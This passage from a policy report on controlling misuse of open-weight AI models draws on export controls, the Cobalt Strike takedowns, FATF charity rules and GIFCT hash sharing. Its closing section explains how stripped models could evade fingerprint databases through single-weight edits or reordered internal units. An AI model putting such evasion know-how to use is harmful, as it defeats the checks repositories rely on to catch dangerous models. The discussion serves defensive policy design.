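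The proposal drew "a deluge" of comments, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Many warned that it would discourage research by "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, objected that the definition covered ordinary products that protect a computer by modifying the code running on it. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes a bigger worry, that defenders in different countries might have needed licences to tell one another about flaws or to share the tools that criminals use to control networks of hijacked computers.

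An exemption for published information made the problem worse. A researcher could post a flaw online, where criminals could see it, without a licence, but might have needed one for the safer choice of reporting it privately to a foreign software company. The control did some harm even without an American rule, because other members had already adopted it. In 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have demonstrated flaws for prizes, because of uncertainty about Japan's version of the control.

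The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Its team included Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or cyber incident response. Moussouris wrote in The Hill that the negotiators wanted to avoid unintended consequences, especially for people defending the internet.

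The United States finally put its version into effect in 2022. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, it restricts exports for malicious purposes and to certain countries and governments, while broadly allowing legitimate security work. The law firm also calls the controls complex, and BIS had to publish a long set of answers to common questions, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). A student who finds a flaw probably can't pay a lawyer to interpret those answers, as a large security company can.

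There is little sign that the control has kept spyware from repressive governments. In 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that clients of NSO Group, an Israeli company, had used its Pegasus spyware against journalists and activists. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but it follows the Wassenaar control lists and had licensed NSO's exports. A licensing system can't protect dissidents if the government issuing the licences is willing to approve the sale.

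The two exemptions are a better precedent than the control. They depend on purpose, which a chatbot usually can't verify. Under an export rule, though, the exporter decides whether an exemption applies, and investigators can check later because reporting a flaw or investigating a break-in leaves records. A law against supplying stripped models could exempt safety testing and incident response in the same way. But these exemptions would not have helped Hugging Face's staff in July 2026, because the obstacle was a company's automated safeguards, not a law.

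### Cobalt Strike

Companies hire security testers to attack their networks and report weaknesses. Many testers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that places an "agent" on a computer and lets the tester control it remotely. Criminals want the same control over computers without the owners' permission.

Cobalt Strike's makers tried to sell it only to legitimate testers. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* reported that a licence cost $3,500 and that buyers faced strict checks. These restrictions made the program harder to get, and Recorded Future found a member of a criminal forum offering $25,000 to anyone in the United States who would buy a licensed copy and hand it over. But other criminals used "cracked" copies, older versions with the licence checks disabled, which are as easy to duplicate as an AI model stripped of its safeguards.

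In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service. According to Microsoft, they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

In April 2023, Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a joint operation with Fortra, which now owns the security tool Cobalt Strike, and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings about cyberattacks. Microsoft's earlier operations had cut criminals off from a particular family of malicious software. This time the partners, backed by a court order, set out to remove every illegal copy of Cobalt Strike, a lawful product.

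The partners looked for servers running unlicensed copies, checked each one and notified the company hosting it, which could take it offline. Police in several countries joined in. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, which culminated in July 2024, flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries. The providers had taken down 593 (86%) by March 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the partners also seized more than 200 malicious domains.

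Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% in two years. In the United States, the time attackers could keep using an unauthorised copy fell to less than a week. Fortra largely credits automation, which let the partners quickly find servers, verify them and send notices. The operation targeted unauthorised copies, so licensed testers could keep working.

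Fortra has a stake in these figures, but others have also seen a decline. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found Cobalt Strike in more than a quarter of its investigations in 2021 and only 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that Cobalt Strike had been the most common malicious program for five years before falling to fourth place. The takedowns may not explain the whole decline, because Mandiant also found some attackers relying more on tools already present in a victim's network, which are harder to detect.

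Spamhaus, which tracks the servers that criminals use to control hijacked computers, also recorded a large drop. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2025 and 1,110 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 68%. Fortra had already announced its 80% reduction before the first of those counts, so the two organisations were evidently measuring different things. Spamhaus does not say whether the takedowns or a change in criminals' tactics caused the drop.

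Criminals seem to have switched tools. Over the same period, Spamhaus' count of servers running Sliver, a free and open-source testing program, rose from 1,904 to 3,008, which put Sliver in first place. The increase equals almost half of the decline in Cobalt Strike servers. The combined total for Cobalt Strike, Sliver and Havoc, a third testing program, fell by 24%, from 5,870 to 4,475, while the total for servers of all kinds fell by 30%. Criminals were therefore using Cobalt Strike much less, but testing tools as a group had not declined relative to other malicious software.

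Other data suggest a smaller decline. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike was still the most prominent program of its kind in 2025, although its share of detected servers had fallen. Recorded Future (2026), published in September, still listed it among the tools most often associated with what attackers do after breaking in.

The operation against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike had an advantage that a coalition on open-weight models would mostly lack. Fortra sells licences for the tool, so a host could treat an unlicensed copy as illegal without asking what its user intended. Most open-weight models, like the open-source tool Sliver, carry licences that let anyone run and change them, so a coalition would find few unauthorised copies to take down.

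Cobalt Strike's servers were also visible to researchers because they have to communicate with hijacked computers over the internet, whereas a model on a laptop need not communicate with anything. The approach would work best against companies that openly sell access to models stripped of their safeguards, because testers can buy an account and see what the model answers. Fast automated notices to the sellers' hosting companies could then make the business expensive to run. Some customers would probably switch to another model, as criminals switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver.

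### Charities and terrorist financing

Money is easy to move, and a terrorist's donation looks much like anyone else's. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. After September 11, 2001, it adopted what is now Recommendation 8, under which countries should protect non-profit organisations from misuse by terrorists. FATF can't fine governments, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks become wary of the listed countries, so governments have good reason to look strict.

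Many governments applied FATF's recommendation far too broadly. BCSDN, a network of civil society groups in the Balkans, says that governments misunderstood and misapplied it, which led to "excessive and restrictive measures" on such groups. Some governments may have been glad of an excuse to restrict them. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges, and presented it as a response to FATF's standards. Turkish prosecutors had brought such charges against many of the government's critics.

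Banks can do as much harm without any bad motive. A bank might earn $500 a year from a charity's account and see a one in 10,000 chance each year that some of the money will reach a terrorist group and lead to a $100 million fine. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, so the bank closes the account, although 9,999 out of 10,000 such charities would have caused no trouble. Keeping the account is profitable only if the chance is below one in 200,000, which few charities working near a war could prove.

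An inference provider would make the same calculation if courts could hold it liable for any attack that a customer planned. It might earn only a few hundred dollars a year from a hobbyist or a small human rights group, so it would have little reason to investigate whether either was dangerous. Legislators could change this by protecting companies from liability if they carried out specified checks and kept records of them.

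FATF began studying the unintended effects of its standards in 2021 and concluded that "countries often poorly apply" its risk-based approach, as quoted by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF. It revised Recommendation 8 in November 2023. *New publications from the FATF* (2023), by Malta's financial intelligence agency, the FIAU, explains that the revision was meant to address measures that some countries had applied too widely, harming legitimate non-profits.

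Under the revised text, countries should first identify which organisations meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, broadly those that raise or distribute money for charitable and similar purposes. They should then assess the risk that terrorists will misuse these organisations, and adopt "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures" where there is a risk. FATF notes that only a small portion of them may face a high risk.

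The revision also limits what countries need to demand of charities. Governments need not make charities check their donors and partners as a bank checks its customers, according to *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector* by Philea, a European association of foundations. Where a charity's own controls are good enough, the authorities may not need to do anything more. A draft stated that measures out of proportion to the risk do not comply with the recommendation, so a government could fail to comply by being too strict, according to The Hindu's *FATF trying to prevent overuse of counter-terror financing rules in non-profit sector*.

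FATF's *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* came out at the same time and was the first of its kind to include examples of bad practice. Guidance for AI companies could also include such examples, like a repository demanding a passport from everyone who downloads a small model, or a provider closing an account because of one question about explosives.

There is much less evidence that governments and banks now treat charities better. Much of the praise came from organisations that had campaigned for the change and were judging the new text. ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, published its analysis in December 2023, a month after the revision, when there was no new practice to examine. FATF began a new round of country evaluations in 2024 that will take about six years, so many countries have not yet been evaluated under the revised text.

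There is some reason to doubt that the 2023 revision of Recommendation 8 worked. FATF had revised it in 2016 to stress that not all charities were at risk, and five years later still found countries applying the approach badly. The 2023 text is clearer, but a bank that fears a fine has the same incentives as before. To learn whether the revision worked, regulators would need to count how many charities lost accounts or waited months for transfers, and compare this with the period before 2023. A coalition on open-weight models could avoid this difficulty by recording refusals and appeals from the start.

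### Terrorist content and the fingerprint database

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images and videos. Islamic State's supporters had been posting the same material on one site after another, and each company had to find it separately. The four companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) the following year.

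GIFCT (2025) reports that its membership had grown to 33 platforms by the end of 2024. A record seven more joined in 2025, including Anthropic and GitHub but not Hugging Face, according to *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026).

To join, companies must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. In return, they get access to the database, research and warnings during attacks. Signing a pledge, such as the Safety by Design commitments on child abuse material, usually doesn't bring such benefits. In 2024, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency reports.

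Small companies can take part if larger ones help. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site with one employee, began using the database after about a month, with technical help from Facebook. Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, though generally critical of the forum, argues that this was a short time and that others could do the same. Small model repositories and inference providers would need similar help, especially if they had to run tests as well as compare fingerprints.

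When a member finds a terrorist video, it computes a fingerprint, labels it and adds it to the database. Other members can look for matches on their own sites. Nothing is removed automatically, and each member decides what to do about a match, which let companies with different rules cooperate. The database does not contain the video or any information about the person who posted it. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the database is not a model for the warnings about particular customers that inference providers would need.

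At first the database covered only material from groups on the UN Security Council's list. It later added attackers' recordings of their own violence, their manifestos and other types of material. By the end of 2024 it held about 2.3 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos.

Members can record whether they agree that an item belongs in the database, but only about 2% of the fingerprints had any feedback. Members mostly agreed, although the items they chose to check may not be representative. If one company mislabels a news report as propaganda, the mistake can therefore reach others before anybody notices. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* says small companies probably remove matches automatically because they can't afford to review each one.

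The forum's figures measure its activity rather than its effect on terrorism. Members activated its system for responding to attacks seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. The increase could reflect more attacks, broader criteria or better cooperation. Fewer copies of a video may mean fewer recruits, but the number of digital fingerprints doesn't measure recruitment.

### How removals destroyed evidence

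A video of an execution can be both propaganda for the group that filmed it and evidence for a prosecutor, and software that looks for violent or extremist material can easily confuse the two. After YouTube introduced machine learning to find such videos in 2017, activists who documented the Syrian war saw their recordings disappear from the site. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) reported human rights groups' complaints that social networks were routinely removing evidence of war crimes.

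In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the 5,396 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that its reports had cited since 2007 and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were no longer available. It also knew of at least ten convictions in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which photos or videos from social media had played a part. The International Criminal Court used videos from social media to support an arrest warrant over killings in Libya, according to EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools*.

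The losses grew when the pandemic kept human reviewers at home and YouTube relied more on software. The Syrian Archive, which preserves recordings of the war, checked monthly whether posts were still online. Taipei Times (2020) reported the archive's estimate that the share of Syrian human rights videos missing from YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of the year. That is an increase of about half, though the archive called it a rough doubling.

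YouTube's own classifiers flagged much of what it removed and made new errors, so the fingerprint database did not cause all of the wrongful removals. Sharing fingerprints did make errors more likely to spread, but there is no public data on how many war crimes videos were removed because of a shared fingerprint.

In the first three months of 2020, Facebook took down 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda". Users appealed about 180,000 removals, and Facebook restored 22,900 posts, about one in eight of those appealed. It restored another 199,200 without an appeal. All the restored posts together equal about 3.5% of the removals, but the true error rate may be higher because people who have fled a war or died in it can't appeal.

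Persistent work by an outside group, the Syrian Archive, helped restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. This was only a fraction of what YouTube had deleted. One restored account belonged to activists who had documented Islamic State's abuses in Raqqa, so the software had removed some of the best evidence against the group.

Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should quickly take down posts that incite violence, but objects that they did not preserve them where investigators could get access. American law offers a precedent by requiring companies to remove child abuse material, keep it for a fixed period and send a copy to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2022 EU law has required platforms to keep removed terrorist content for six months, so that courts can review the removal and police can investigate. Six months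 is short for war crimes, which prosecutors may take up years later.

A repository that removes a dangerous model should likewise keep a locked copy. Police could compare it with a file on a suspect's computer, and independent testers could check whether the removal was justified. Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they cost more to keep than videos, and thieves might target the collection. But a repository would probably remove far fewer models than the millions of posts social networks remove.

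### Why fingerprints miss altered models

A shared database of fingerprints would be a cheap way for repositories to help one another, but fingerprints work much less well on models than on videos. GIFCT uses cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which identify similar images or videos.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits (ones and zeros). The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files will almost certainly give different ones, so a match is extremely reliable. But the slightest change to a file produces a completely different hash. Canva's *Image Hashing* shows two pictures that look identical but have entirely different hashes, which can happen when a single pixel differs.

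A perceptual hash ignores small details. PDQ, one that Facebook developed for images, also produces 256 bits, but derives them from the broad pattern of light and dark. Software then counts how many bits differ between two images' hashes. Unrelated images differ in about 128 bits on average, because each bit has an even chance of matching. A difference of about 30 or fewer usually means one image is a copy of the other. PDQ can therefore recognise a photograph that somebody has resized or saved at lower quality. Heavier editing can still prevent a match, which may partly explain why the database holds more than five fingerprints for each distinct item.

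Perceptual hashing can also produce errors. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, notes that the method compares how images look rather than what they depict, so it can match similar pictures of different things or fail to match different pictures of the same thing.

An uploader can get a blocked model past a cryptographic hash by slightly changing a single weight, which will not noticeably affect the model's answers. Many people also change model files for ordinary reasons, such as compressing the weights to fit on a laptop, converting them for another program or splitting them into smaller files. Each version has its own hash, so the database needs ten entries to cover a stripped model that a repackager offers at ten levels of compression.

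Engineers could build something like a perceptual hash for models by comparing the overall pattern of their weights. This might show that an upload descends from Llama 3.1 8B, but not whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Removing refusals can change the weights very little, so a copy without them may be closer to the original than a version a hospital has trained for weeks on medical data. A threshold loose enough to flag altered versions of the copy without refusals would then also flag the original and many lawful versions.

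Images and videos rarely have this problem, because a slightly altered execution video still shows an execution. A small alteration to a model can greatly change its behavior, as Tech Against Terrorism found with Llama 3.1 8B. To hide what a model was derived from, an uploader could also reorder the model's internal units along with their connections. The model would give the same answers, but a simple comparison of the weights would no longer find a match.

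Repositories therefore have to test what a model does. They could use exact fingerprints to block known files immediately. They could use similarity to decide which new uploads to test first, such as those that closely resemble a capable model but have no stated changes. A repository that shared a fingerprint could attach the test results, so that others could repeat the test before removing anything.
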